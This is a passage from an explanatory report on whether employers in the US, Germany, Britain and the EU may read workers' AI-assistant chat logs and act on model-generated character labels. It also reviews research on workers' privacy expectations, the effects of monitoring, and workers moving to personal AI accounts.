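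If the supplier is a private American company and she has signed a clear monitoring policy, he can probably read her chats. Federal law does not require him to have a reason. In New York, the firm must also have given her the state's notice. In California, a larger firm would have to explain why reading a month of her chats was reasonably necessary for a purpose it had disclosed, and curiosity about her personality would be a weak justification. Her signature on a policy about company systems would not entitle him to open her personal ChatGPT account.

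If she works for an American city, the result depends on whether she could reasonably expect privacy. A clear policy that managers consistently follow might mean she could not. Otherwise, the city would need a work-related reason to search her logs and would have to keep the search reasonable in scope. The police chief in *Quon* had a specific question about a character limit, and his investigators excluded Quon's off-duty messages. Her manager has no specific question, so he would probably lose.

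In Germany, he should not get the chats even if the firm has told everyone that it keeps them. The Federal Labour Court decided a similar case in 2017. A company had announced that it would log computer use, and then installed a program that recorded a web developer's every keystroke and took regular screenshots. The developer admitted to some private work during office hours. The court held that the company could not use the recordings against him, because it had no concrete suspicion of a crime or serious breach when it made them. It also held that his failure to object to the announcement was not consent. National rules differ elsewhere in the EU, but under the GDPR he would still have to show that reading the chats was necessary, which would be difficult because he could ask her colleagues what she is like to work with.

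In Britain, he would probably be breaking data protection law too, for the same reason. If she found out, she could complain to the regulator or sue for compensation under that law. The proposed code would add little in her case, because it could increase an award only if she had won another claim. If her manager read the chats and thought less of her but took no action against her, she might have no such claim.

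## The law on acting on what logs suggest

Suppose the supplier has read the account manager's chats lawfully. She now applies to lead her team, and HR runs a year of each candidate's chats through a language model. The model labels hers "hostile", mostly because of what she typed after spreadsheets went wrong. Her manager gives the job to someone else and tells her why. Nobody accuses her of breaking a rule or mistreating a colleague.

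Labels like this are weak evidence of how someone treats people, so she has good reason to think the refusal was unfair. Whether she can do anything about it depends on where she works.

### American employers rarely need a good reason

Employment is "at will" by default in every US state except Montana. An employer may dismiss a worker or pass her over for a good reason, a bad one or none, unless a contract or a statute forbids it. Union contracts usually require just cause for discipline, and many government employees have a right to a hearing before they lose their jobs. Without such protections, the account manager has to show that the refusal broke a particular law, and a court won't ask whether she really is hostile.

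The National Labor Relations Act may apply. It protects most private-sector workers, though not supervisors, when they act together over pay or conditions. A private complaint to an AI assistant about her salary probably isn't protected, because she isn't acting with other workers. But the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, also protects workers preparing for group action. She would have a much stronger case if she had asked the assistant to draft a message inviting colleagues to compare salaries and the model had classified that chat as hostile.

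An employer can also break the Act by acting on a guess about what a worker will do. In *Parexel International* (2011), a nurse at a drug-research company complained to her supervisor about other people's raises, and the company dismissed her because it worried that she would discuss pay with her colleagues. The board called this an unlawful pre-emptive strike, even though she had not organised anything. A firm that passed over people because their prompts suggested they might start a union would be doing much the same.

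Employers may not spy on organising either, so they probably may not search the logs for the word "union". In 2022 the board's general counsel proposed presuming some intrusive electronic monitoring unlawful, but her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

### When a personality score becomes a medical test

The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from giving staff medical examinations or asking whether they have a disability, unless the examination or question is job-related and necessary for the business. Ordinary personality tests don't count as medical examinations, according to guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the Act. The leading case on which tests count as medical is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), which concerned promotions.

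Three brothers named Karraker worked in Illinois for Rent-A-Center, a chain that rents out furniture and appliances. Applicants for management jobs had to take tests that included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which psychologists use to help diagnose mental disorders. The company would not promote anyone whose answers deviated too far from its ideal profile, and all three brothers failed.

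The federal appeals court held that the questionnaire was a medical examination, even though Rent-A-Center argued that it had been used only to measure work-related traits and that no psychologist had interpreted the answers. The questionnaire was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness, and using it could harm the prospects of people with a mental illness, whatever the company meant to measure.

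It is unclear how a court would apply this to a language model, which can look for almost anything in the same chats. Asking it to rate hostility resembles an ordinary personality test, while asking it to look for signs of depression is much closer to the questionnaire in *Karraker*. A neuroticism score falls somewhere between them, because the trait includes anxiety and low mood. HR's instructions to the model might be the best evidence of what kind of test it was. The employer could also argue that analysing old messages is not an "examination", since nobody asked the worker anything.

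Other parts of the Act could matter more in practice. It forbids selection criteria that tend to screen out a person with a disability, unless the criteria are job-related. An autistic worker whom the model labelled hostile because she leaves out pleasantries could rely on this rule without statistics about autistic people in general. The Act also protects people whose employer wrongly believes they have an impairment. If a manager denies a worker a promotion because an assistant's memory contains the note "suffers from anxiety", the worker may have a claim even if she has never had an anxiety disorder.

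The Act protects someone who has actually mistreated a colleague much less. An employer can generally hold disabled workers to the same job-related rules of conduct as everyone else, even if the disability contributed to the behaviour.

### Unequal errors as discrimination

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), it has also covered disparate impact, which occurs when a test that applies to everyone excludes one group more often than others. The employer then has to show that the test relates to the job.

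The invented firm described earlier used a model that marked down people who write in a second language, flagging 22% of them and 10% of everyone else. If the firm refuses to promote anyone flagged, 78% of the second-language writers and 90% of the others remain eligible, so the first rate is about 87% of the second. Under the "four-fifths rule", a guideline adopted in 1978, federal agencies usually don't treat a ratio of 80% or more as evidence of discrimination. The firm would pass, even though its model flags second-language writers more than twice as often as everyone else.

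The guideline is only a rule of thumb, and a statistical test can give a different result. With 50 second-language writers among 1,000 workers, the gap is about 2.7 standard deviations, and courts often regard a gap of more than two or three as too large to attribute to chance. The workers would still need to connect language with national origin, since Title VII doesn't mention language. If they did, the firm would have to defend a score that, when based on ordinary assistant chats, ranks people barely better than chance.

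The account manager's harder problem is discovering the pattern, because she knows only her own label. She also can't expect much federal help, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Workers are mostly left to bring these cases on their own.

### Profiles from an outside firm

The supplier could have sent the chats to an analytics company and received a report on each candidate. The Fair Credit Reporting Act might then apply. Despite its name, the Act covers companies that regularly compile or evaluate information about people's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" for others to use in decisions such as promotions. If it does apply, the employer must tell the worker in a separate document that it may obtain such a report, get her written permission, and give her a copy before acting on it.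 She can dispute anything inaccurate in the report.

Since 2003 the Act has made an exception for outside investigations of suspected misconduct. If the supplier hires a firm to find out whether she copied the client list, it doesn't need her permission. If it then takes action against her, it only has to give her a summary of the firm's report. American law therefore protects her less when an outside firm investigates her conduct than when it reports on her character.

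A vendor could argue that it only supplies software and that the employer produces the report. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, advised employers that the Act could cover algorithmic scores of workers. It withdrew the advice in May 2025, but the Act hasn't changed. If the vendor's own HR staff run the model and keep the results, the Act probably doesn't apply.

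### State rules on automated decisions

Of the three main state laws on AI in employment decisions, only Illinois's is already fully in force. Since January 1, 2026, it has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and has required them to notify workers when they use AI in covered decisions (Inside Privacy, 2026). Those decisions include promotion, discipline and discharge (Workforce Bulletin, 2026). The state proposed detailed notice rules in May 2026 but withdrew them in June (Seyfarth, *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules*, 2026), so employers must give notice without knowing exactly what it should contain.

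Illinois workers can file a complaint with the state or sue, according to SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*. The account manager could complain that nobody told her about the model. To challenge being labeled hostile, she would have to show discrimination.

California's new privacy rules apply from January 1, 2027, mainly to mid-size and large for-profit employers, as Littler notes. They cover promotions, according to Squire Patton Boggs, but only if software substantially replaces human judgement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement is enough to avoid the rules if the person deciding knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who simply accepted the word "hostile" would not meet these conditions. The firm would then have had to warn the account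 manager in advance and offer her either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who could overturn the decision.

A firm covered by the California rules may have duties even if a manager makes the decision properly. According to Squire Patton Boggs, the firm must carry out a risk assessment before it uses automated processing to infer things like a worker's reliability, predispositions or behaviour from systematic observation. The worker may also be able to demand to see those inferences. California's attorney general has concluded, according to Ezel, that people's right to know what a business holds about them extends to inferences it has drawn to build a profile. Akin Gump notes that the state's anti-discrimination rules have expressly covered automated employment decisions since October 2025.

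A 2025 California bill would have stopped employers from using AI to infer workers' religion or other protected characteristics, or to discipline them for unionising. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as overly broad (Bloomberg Government, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025). In August 2026 the legislature passed a narrower bill, which would bar employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline anyone (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). Employers should check whether Newsom signed it. Even if he did, it might not cover refused promotions, because they aren't normally a form of discipline.

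Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions from January 1, 2027 in which a model's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, even if a person makes the decision. The employer must give notice beforehand. If it decides against the worker, it must explain within 30 days what it decided and what part the software played. The worker can then ask for a human review, which the employer must provide where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and not default to the model's answer.

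The primary evidence in her case is the chats, and a reviewer who opened them would see the three failed merges. Her right to corrections is narrower. If the model had mistaken a customer's pasted insults for her own words, she could ask the firm to correct the error. But the law doesn't require employers to correct "opinions, predictions, scores", and "hostile" is probably an opinion or a prediction.

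Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on automated decision-making on November 19, 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains that if an employer looks at a score or classification while deciding, the rules presume that it influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the manager independently reviewed other substantial information and had the time and authority to do so. Evidence that the manager has sometimes decided against the software also helps. If a worker asks for a human review, AI "may not assist" with the review. An August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would also have required employers to identify any inference behind a refusal and the personal data it came from. The department later revised that draft.

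The Colorado law has gaps that matter for AI logs. It covers employment opportunities that create or may create "an employer-employee relationship", so a firm could argue that it doesn't cover promoting an existing employee. That argument is probably weak, because the law expressly protects employees and covers decisions about pay. The law excludes cybersecurity and fraud-prevention activities, and a firm might claim that the exclusion covers a risk score for data theft. It also excludes tools that only summarise information for a human reader. If the model had summarised her chats without rating them and her manager had thought of the word "hostile" himself, the firm might have had no duties under the law.

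Nobody can enforce Colorado's new AI law yet. The AI company xAI sued over the law's predecessor in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and the US Justice Department joined the challenge (Holland & Knight, 2026). Enforcement is on hold until two weeks after the judge rules, according to Staney. After that, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and employers will usually have 60 days to fix a violation first. The state has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, criticises that promise as too vague for businesses to plan around. Workers can't sue under the law, but Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) notes that they can still bring ordinary discrimination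 claims over decisions that AI influenced.

### Europe's limits on automated decisions

In the EU, the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. Being refused a promotion probably counts as a significant effect. The exceptions are decisions that the law authorises, that a contract makes necessary, or to which the person has explicitly consented, but an employee's consent is rarely valid. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the employee can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

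A 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, makes it harder for the supplier to argue, as it might, that her manager made the decision, not the model. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores and left banks to decide whom to lend to. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily. By that reasoning, if her manager saw the word "hostile" and checked nothing else, labelling her was itself an automated decision. If he read the chats and talked to her colleagues first, the right probably wouldn't apply.

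She can also ask to see the label, which counts as her personal data. If the decision was automated, the firm must explain how it used that data to reach the result, and in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) the Court of Justice held that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation. Getting the label changed is harder because, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, no simple fact shows whether someone is hostile.

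The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates the tools themselves. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to help decide promotions or dismissals, allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate their performance and behaviour. Such systems are legal, but vendors must test them, document them and declare their accuracy. Declaring accuracy would be a real change for products like the risk detectors that now come without published error rates. Employers must assign trained people to oversee a high-risk system and tell workers and their representatives before using it. Anyone rejected partly because of the system's output can demand an explanation of its role in the decision. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2, 2027.

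A firm whose HR department uses a general-purpose assistant to rate candidates could end up with more duties than one that buys a specialised product. The firm may be giving the assistant a new, high-risk purpose, and the Act can then treat it as the system's provider, with the same duties as a vendor.

### Anger in text and anger in a voice

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, which is data about a person's body or physical behaviour, such as their face or voice. The ban therefore does not appear to cover a model that detects hostility in the text of someone's chats.

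The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply the ban in the same way. Under them, the ban doesn't cover software that infers emotion from written text to identify an article's tone, because the words are not biometric data, but it does cover software that infers emotion from the way someone types. So the ban doesn't apply if the model labelled the account manager hostile because of her swear words, but it does if the model used the speed and rhythm of her keystrokes, or the tone of her voice as she dictated the same words. The guidelines aren't binding, and a court could read the Act more broadly.

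This distinction is odd for a worker, since the words may reveal more than the typing rhythm. A separate EU law on platform work avoids it, but that law covers people who get jobs through an app, such as delivery riders and drivers, and not ordinary employees like the account manager. It forbids platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems to process any data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, or to predict whether workers will exercise rights such as joining a union. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write these rules into national law.

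The AI Act also bans using AI to predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime, but it allows AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The distinction is similar to that between calling the account manager disloyal and checking whether she exported the client list. However, the Commission treats this ban mainly as a limit on the police and those acting for them, so a private firm that scores its own staff to protect its own business probably falls outside it.

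### Britain's test of reasonableness

British law gives employees much more protection against dismissal than against a refused promotion. A dismissal for misconduct must pass the *Burchell* test, fall within the range of reasonable responses and follow a fair procedure. The tribunal reviews the employer's decision rather than substituting its own. Employees currently need two years' service to bring most unfair dismissal claims, but will need only six months from January 1, 2027.

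The employer must also have a reason that the law recognises, such as conduct, capability or redundancy. Character isn't on the list, but the law also allows dismissal for "some other substantial reason". In *Perkin v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2005), a hospital trust had dismissed its finance director, whose aggressive manner had made him hard to work with and lost him his colleagues' trust. The Court of Appeal held that personality cannot in itself justify a dismissal, but that the way it shows itself at work can, so the trust could dismiss him. It would be much harder to justify dismissing the account manager for a temper she had shown only to her AI assistant.

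But she hasn't lost her job, so she can't claim unfair dismissal. She could resign and argue that the firm had destroyed the trust between them, but that would be risky over one refused promotion. If the model's errors fall on a protected group, she would do better to claim under the Equality Act 2010, which covers promotion.

The Supreme Court made such claims easier in *Essop v Home Office* (2017). British civil servants who wanted promotion to certain grades had to pass a general skills test. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody could explain why. The court held that the claimants had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had failed because of that disadvantage, but didn't have to explain why the disadvantage existed. The employer could then try to justify the test. The ruling matters for language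 models because even their makers often can't tell why a model scored one person's writing worse than another's.

Britain's rule on automated decisions is looser than the EU's. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an employer can usually let software make a significant decision about a worker if the employer tells her about the decision, lets her respond, and lets her contest it and have a human intervene. The limits are stricter for decisions that use sensitive data such as health information.

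### If the manager reads the chats himself

Many of these rights depend on how much the manager relied on the model. The table shows which rules on automated decisions would apply to the account manager's refusal in three versions of the story, assuming the state laws are in force and cover her employer.

| How the manager decided | California | Colorado | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He accepted the label and read nothing else | Advance notice, and an opt-out or a human appeal | Notice, an explanation and usually a human review | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Lawful with safeguards |
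| He saw the label, then read the chats and spoke to her colleagues | No opt-out or appeal | The same duties, unless the firm proves his review was independent | No right against automated decisions, but AI Act duties from December 2027 | No automated-decision safeguards |
| He read the chats himself and used no model | None | None | None | None |

In the last version, the employee loses most of the new protections, although the manager's judgement may be no better than the model's. BT's managers misread a worker's messages without using AI. A manager who knows the employee may also let an old grudge influence how he reads her logs, and he is less likely than a model to produce a score that she can ask to see.

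General data protection law would still apply in Europe and Britain, and the firm would struggle to show that it needed her chats to choose a team leader. In most American states, her manager could tell her that he had turned her down for swearing at a spreadsheet tool, and she would have no claim unless she could show discrimination or another unlawful reason.

If she had sent the same insults to a colleague, the firm could act on them in all three countries. An American employer could dismiss her the same day. A British employer would first have to investigate and consider whether a warning was enough. German law treats dismissal for conduct separately from dismissal for reasons such as long illness, and in a conduct case the firm would normally have to warn her first and give her a chance to stop.

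## What workers expect and how monitoring changes their behaviour

In most American states, the account manager's employer could lawfully read her chats and hold them against her. She may still feel wronged, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers one explanation. It holds that people respect someone's privacy when they pass on information in ways that fit the setting in which she shared it. A doctor can describe a patient's rash to a specialist without invading the patient's privacy, but would invade it by telling the patient's boss.

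*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sets out five parts of any exchange of information: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the terms of sharing. Suppose an account manager types to her workplace assistant, "I'm so stressed that I've stopped sleeping. Can you help me plan next week?" Months later, the compliance team sends the prompt to her manager, who is choosing a team leader.

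| Part | When she types the prompt | When her manager reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The account manager | The compliance team |
| Recipient | The assistant | Her manager |
| Subject | The account manager | The account manager |
| Type of information | A request for help, with a remark about sleep | Evidence about an employee's health |
| Terms of sharing | To plan a week's work | To decide whether she can cope with promotion |

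Her words and the subject of the exchange are the same in both columns, but everything else about the exchange is different. If she had told her manager herself, she could have chosen the time and mentioned that the stress would end with the quarter.

Theory alone isn't enough to determine whether reading a worker's logs breaks a norm, because workplace assistants are too new for people to have agreed on one. A worker who thinks of the assistant as company email will expect the firm to look at it sometimes, while one who thinks of it as a notebook will not. Researchers therefore have to ask people what they find acceptable.

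### What ChatGPT users find acceptable

Tran and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate short invented scenarios in which somebody shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations with an outside recipient. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the participant had consented. Each person rated 30 scenarios from 0 to 100 for how appropriate and how concerning they were.

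The average rating was 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. The recipient made no detectable difference. Appropriateness ratings for a hospital, an insurance company, a big tech company, a government agency, a charity and two kinds of university researcher were all within about 1.5 points of one another. The purpose mattered just as little, whether it was fighting terrorism, personalising advertising or assessing mental health.

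Safeguards raised the appropriateness rating only slightly. Sharing the conversations without telling the participant lowered it by about 4 points compared with asking for consent in advance. Leaving in personally identifying details lowered it by another 2, and failing to anonymise the conversations lowered it by 1.4. The estimated rating was about 41 for a hospital that used all three safeguards and about 34 for one that used none, both below the neutral score of 50. A manager who wants to know what a particular employee is like can't use anonymised conversations.

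None of the seven recipients was an employer. Most participants used free accounts, so they were probably thinking about their own ChatGPT history rather than an employer's tool. Participants also had to take in seven details thirty times, and some may have stopped noticing the recipient. We therefore can't conclude that workers don't care whether a manager or a hospital reads their chats. On work specifically, people found it no more acceptable to share the chats in which they had sought help with their jobs than to share all their chats.

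### Studies that ask about employers

*Surveillance and the future of work*, by Vitak and Zimmer, reports an autumn 2020 survey of 645 Americans who had worked from home during the pandemic. Each person rated 35 vignettes about a company that was starting to collect data on its staff. The average rating for appropriateness was 4.17 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint, so these workers did not reject monitoring as such.

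Participants' ratings depended most on the type of data. They found it less appropriate for an employer to collect work chat messages than work emails, and they objected more to data about mental health, social media posts and images of their home workspace. They were also less willing to accept monitoring for promotion decisions than monitoring to check that people followed workplace rules. Vitak and Zimmer do not list protecting trade secrets or information security among the purposes that participants disliked more.

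Participants found it about as acceptable for a direct supervisor to receive the data as for HR or IT, and objected more to teammates seeing it. If these attitudes carry over to AI assistants, workers would object less to the manager reading the account manager's prompt than to what the prompt contains and why the manager wants it. But the vignettes did not mention AI assistants, and attitudes may have changed since 2020.

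More recent evidence about chatbots and employers is thin. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports interviews with 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom named unwanted sharing of their chats with employers, insurers or other third parties as a prime concern. Some workers are willing to share messages if they expect to benefit. In a survey by the software company Qualtrics, described by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), 43% would probably or definitely let their company see their work messages and emails to help fix problems at work, but this does not mean they would let a manager use the messages to judge them.

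### The employer's case

The supplier could answer that the account manager was using a tool the company pays for, on company time, after a clear warning that it keeps the chats, and that she could have confided in a friend instead. It also has to protect clients and colleagues, who need the firm to find out about a leak or a threat.

This is a good case for keeping logs and searching them for particular dangers, but a weaker one for letting a manager browse them. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026), a review of research on monitoring, favours monitoring that focuses on the people and situations that create the risk, including careless as well as malicious staff.

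Owning the tool also doesn't settle who may read what people type into it. The firm owns the furniture in its first-aid room, but few people would think this entitles a manager to sit in while an employee talks to the nurse. An AI assistant, unlike a nurse, owes nobody confidentiality, but the comparison still shows that people's expectations depend on what they use something for as well as who paid for it.

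The argument that workers were warned about monitoring assumes that they could have refused it. *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues, 2023) examined that assumption by asking 15 people, including managers, software developers and union organisers, to imagine an optional app that tracked their wellbeing through a work computer and a wearable sensor. Participants doubted that it would really be optional. One said that raising concerns with a manager would mean "outing yourself as someone with concerns", and another, who was autistic, did not want to explain an objection because doing so would reveal the autism. One participant thought that an invitation would be coercive if the firm singled somebody out, but fine if everyone received it. The sample was small and recruited mainly through the researchers' contacts, so the study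 can't show how common these worries are, but it does show how workers can agree to monitoring without feeling free to refuse.

Refusing is even harder when the job requires the tool. Staff at the medical-device company that set a monthly query target could not avoid leaving a log, though they could choose what to put in it.

That choice is less deliberate than it sounds, because a chatbot encourages people to confide. It replies at once and appears sympathetic, never shocked. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) often told chatbots things they would not tell another person, because the conversation felt private and free of judgement. Many of these disclosures, including diagnoses and accounts of trauma, came up while people were using the chatbot for something else.

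In *A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot* (2025), several users felt confident about Copilot because their data was "all stored internally". Internal storage protects their data from outsiders, but it also allows their employer to search their chats, so workers may find it more reassuring than they should.

### How far notice helps

In the experiment by Tran and colleagues, telling people about the collection was almost as good as asking for their consent, and both were better than saying nothing. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, found that workers have more positive attitudes towards employers that monitor openly and less invasively. Cawley (2026) reports in *Almost all workers want their employers to legally have to disclose AI monitoring* that workers also want to be told.

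Many workers miss the notice that they are being monitored, or never get one. SSRC's *Workers’ Attitudes toward Increased Surveillance during and after the Covid-19 Pandemic*, which draws on the survey by Vitak and Zimmer, reports that 23% of workers weren't sure whether their employer had introduced new monitoring technology or changed its policies. Morning Consult's *Many Tech Employees Say They’d Quit Rather Than Be Monitored During Work* (2022) reports that in a 2022 poll of 750 technology workers, about seven in ten believed their company did not monitor them. Some of them were probably right, but one would expect technology workers to know whether they were monitored.

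Better notices could fix that, but not the imbalance of power. A worker who can't afford to leave learns only that someone may be reading. A technology worker with three job offers can leave if they object to the monitoring, but a call-centre worker with rent due probably can't. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker told the Associated Press that the workers with the least power tend to be the "testing grounds" for the more intrusive kinds of data collection, as ABC News reports.

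A notice also covers only the uses it names, but the firm could announce that it will use prompts for any purpose, including judging character. The account manager could not then claim that the firm had misled her, but she could still object that it was wrong to subject her to this. If an announcement were enough to make a practice acceptable, an employer could justify anything by announcing it. Vitak and Zimmer note that when a new practice breaks the norms of a setting, contextual integrity calls for a wider look at its moral and political implications. For AI logs, that means asking whether reading them helps the workplace serve its purpose better.

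### Effects on performance, stress and satisfaction

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 samples from earlier research on monitoring, from call recording to computer tracking. The fourth outcome they examined was counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting time, misusing resources and humiliating colleagues.

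| Outcome | Samples | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | -.10 | -.16 to -.04 |
| Stress | 34 | .11 | .05 to .17 |
| Performance | 32 | -.01 | -.06 to .03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | .09 | .02 to .16 |

These effects are small. If a firm monitored half its staff, a correlation of .11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker was more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time. The harm may be greater in real jobs than in laboratories, since the correlation with stress was .16 in field studies and zero in laboratory ones. The harm also seems to depend on what the employer does with the data. Monitoring's correlation with job satisfaction was -.25 where it came with performance targets and -.31 where the system gave workers feedback.

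The performance result is a problem for employers because Siegel and colleagues describe maintaining performance as the most prominent justification for monitoring. But it doesn't show that monitoring is useless, since some monitoring has other aims. A firm that scans prompts for passwords is trying to prevent leaks, and measuring how fast people work can't show whether the scans prevent them.

Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and the researchers last searched in April 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many of the field studies took place in call centres, where workers usually know that someone may be listening. A worker could find it less stressful to have her AI logs read than her calls monitored, because nobody is timing her, or more stressful, because she has told the assistant more than she would say on a call.

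### Whether monitoring increases rule-breaking

The positive correlation between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour suggests that monitored workers break slightly more rules, but monitoring may not be the cause. For example, a firm that has suffered thefts is more likely to install cameras. Only one of the studies behind this result took place in a laboratory, where researchers can control who is monitored.

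Siegel and colleagues also estimate that the true correlation varies widely between studies, with a standard deviation of .16. If the correlations are normally distributed around the average of .09, monitoring is associated with less rule-breaking in about 29% of settings. An employer can't tell from the average whether its own workplace is one of them.

Experiments are better evidence about causes than surveys. Advisory Board's *Why intensive employee monitoring can actually backfire* (2022) summarises research by Chase Thiel, Julena Bonner and colleagues. They first surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that monitored workers were more likely to say they did things like take unapproved breaks and steal office equipment. They then told half of a group of 200 employees that they were under electronic surveillance, and gave the whole group tasks on which they could cheat. Those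 who had been told they were under surveillance cheated more.

Thiel and colleagues think that monitored people feel less responsible for their actions and so become more willing to act against their own moral standards. Treating people fairly weakened the effect. If Thiel and colleagues are right, a worker whose prompts are scanned may stop considering whether she should paste in a client's file, and rely on the scanner to flag it instead. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI assistants.

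Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, hired people for short online jobs in which the researchers could observe misconduct. Telling workers about the organisation's values, for instance through an ethics code, reduced misconduct. Also telling them that the organisation was monitoring them largely cancelled that benefit, possibly because they felt less trusted.

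Both experiments used brief tasks with little at stake. Employees who risk a good salary by cheating have much more to lose, so the threat of discovery may deter them more. The experiments give good reason to doubt that monitoring always improves conduct, but they don't show that it usually makes conduct worse.

### Workers who hide their AI use

Many workers use AI where their employer can't easily see it. In a survey that researchers described in Fast Company Middle East, about 70% of employees who use AI at work relied on free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, with some using both. In the same survey, 47% admitted using AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, and 63% had seen colleagues do so. In the July 2026 survey that KRDO published, 57.6% of workers used AI for their jobs, and 36.8% did so at least partly through a personal account.

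Companies with something to sell have produced the more dramatic figures on secrecy. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites a software vendor's survey in which two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools. BetaNews' *Shadow AI?* reports a marketing agency's finding that 45% of American workers had used AI without telling a manager. Not telling a manager is weak evidence of secrecy, since few people report routine uses such as spell-checking.

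The evidence doesn't show that monitoring is to blame for all of this. The main reasons people gave the marketing agency were unclear rules and fear of seeming lazy, incompetent or dishonest. Others may use a personal account because their employer provides nothing, or because they prefer it. These surveys show that workers have an alternative if they stop trusting the company assistant, but not how many have switched because a manager might read their chats.

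*Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 224 European workers who used ChatGPT for work. Those with greater privacy concerns used it less often and for fewer kinds of task, especially in organisations with no policy on generative AI. People in organisations with a policy used it for a wider range of tasks. Clear rules may make workers more willing to use AI, although organisations that welcome AI may just be more likely to write policies. The survey measured general concerns about online privacy, not fear of an employer, and it left out anyone whose worries had put them off using ChatGPT completely.

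### What a firm loses when workers stop confiding

Suppose that staff at the supplier put client details into AI tools 100 times a month, 80 times in workplace accounts and 20 times in personal ones. Then the account manager's colleagues hear that she lost a promotion over her chats, and some of them start using their own accounts, so the split becomes 50 and 50. Staff are disclosing just as much as before, but the number of disclosures outside the firm's control has risen from 20 to 50. The firm could mistake this for progress, because its scanner now finds 50 disclosures instead of 80.

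The firm may also lose some early warnings. An employee who has clicked on a suspicious link might ask the assistant, "Have I just given someone my password?" In a workplace account, that question could alert the security team within minutes. But if she thinks her manager might see it as carelessness, she may ask on her own phone or not ask at all. Someone who wants to know whether a remark she overheard counts as harassment may do the same.

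Logs would be a poorer guide to workers who hold back what they write. Sam Illingworth has never put anything personal into his institution's Copilot, and he describes his Teams messages as "dry to the point of dullness", although he has no evidence that anyone reads them. A manager who judged him by those records would learn mostly that he is careful about what he puts in them. Workers who know less about logging would go on confiding in the assistant, so comparing their logs with his would partly measure how much each person knew about the software. This problem is subtler than the deliberate gaming of risk scores, because it can arise even when nobody is hiding wrongdoing.

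This argument may overstate how much staff would change their behaviour, because people often say that they care about privacy and then carry on as before. Tran and colleagues found that 82% of their participants considered chatbot conversations sensitive, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) used language models to predict how 1,000 people in five earlier studies had answered questions about sharing data, and found that people's stated attitudes to privacy were often not the best basis for a prediction. A workplace assistant that can open the files staff need is also more convenient than a personal one that can't. If convenience matters more to staff than privacy, most would keep using the workplace assistant much as they do now, and the supplier would lose less than in the example with invented numbers.

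The supplier would find it hard to tell whether a fall in worrying prompts meant that staff had become more careful or that they were now typing the same things somewhere else. It could count visits to outside AI sites from its own network, but that would be another form of monitoring, and it would miss everything people typed on their phones.
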